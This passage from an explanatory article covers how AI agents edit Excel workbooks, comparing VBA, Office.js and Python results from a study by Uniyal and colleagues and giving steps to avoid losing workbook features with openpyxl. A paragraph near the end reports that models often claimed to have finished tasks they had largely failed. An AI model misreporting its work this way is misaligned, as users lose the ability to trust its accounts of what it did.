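All six models scored highest with VBA, and three scored at least 15 points higher than they did with Python. Uniyal and colleagues attribute this to the richer set of commands in Excel's own interfaces. An agent can create a pivot table with a single VBA call, whereas the Python agents had to compute the summary in pandas and write the results into cells with openpyxl. But even with VBA and partial credit, no model scored above 10% on pivot tables.

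The evidence for Office.js is weaker. Uniyal and colleagues write that both Office.js and VBA consistently beat Python, but in their results the two larger GPT models did worse with Office.js. Some of that difference may be chance. When they repeated the Python test three times, GPT-5.4's score fell from 20.0% to an average of 14.8%, almost the same as its Office.js score. The GPT models also had more trouble getting Office.js code to run, with a failed-call rate 17 percentage points higher than in Python.

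These scores don't measure preservation, because the graders ignore what was already in the workbook and compare only what the agent added with what it should have added. The study therefore gives a reason to prefer VBA for creating pivot tables and similar objects, but not for preserving existing features. VBA is still preferable for preserving the budget's slicer, because Excel does the saving.

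### If openpyxl is the only way

An agent that can run openpyxl can also run the ZIP script above, so it rarely has to use openpyxl to change a single figure. It is more likely to need openpyxl for a larger job, such as adding a formatted sheet with several charts. In that case it can still limit the damage:

1. **Keep the original.** The agent works on a copy and never saves under the original name.
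2. **List what is in the file.** This has to come from the ZIP archive, not from scripts based on openpyxl, such as those in the spreadsheet skill from Nous Research.
3. **Try a save without an edit.** Done before the real work starts, this comparison tells the agent which losses to expect.
4. **Rebuild what openpyxl can represent.** The agent can recreate the cost-centre dropdown in the original form, with the error message switched on. It can't do this for the slicer.
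5. **Save under a new name and compare again.** The new file needs the same extension as the old one, and `keep_vba` if it contains macros.

If the edit will still remove a feature, the agent could write to the user: "I can add the new sheet, but the edited copy will lose the buttons that filter the summary on the second sheet. Your original file will stay as it is. Should I go ahead?" This describes the feature as the user knows it and doesn't mention openpyxl.

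If nobody is available to answer, the agent should stop unless it already has permission for the loss. The NuGet library *OfficeIMO.Excel 3.2.7* already works this way. When a script tries to save a workbook in the older .xls format, the library stops with an error that lists any features it can't write. It also won't convert older files with unsupported content until the programmer explicitly allows the loss. A developer could put the same check around openpyxl, using the trial save to decide when to stop.

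The user shouldn't have to rely on the agent's word that everything is still there. Uniyal and colleagues found that models often claimed to have finished tasks they had almost entirely failed (80.7% for Claude models and 43.2% for GPT models). The agent can give the user much better evidence by attaching a list of the workbook's features from before and after the save.

Once the user has accepted the new file, it may need the old name because other workbooks link to `budget.xlsm` by name. The user can then move the original to a backup folder and rename the new file.
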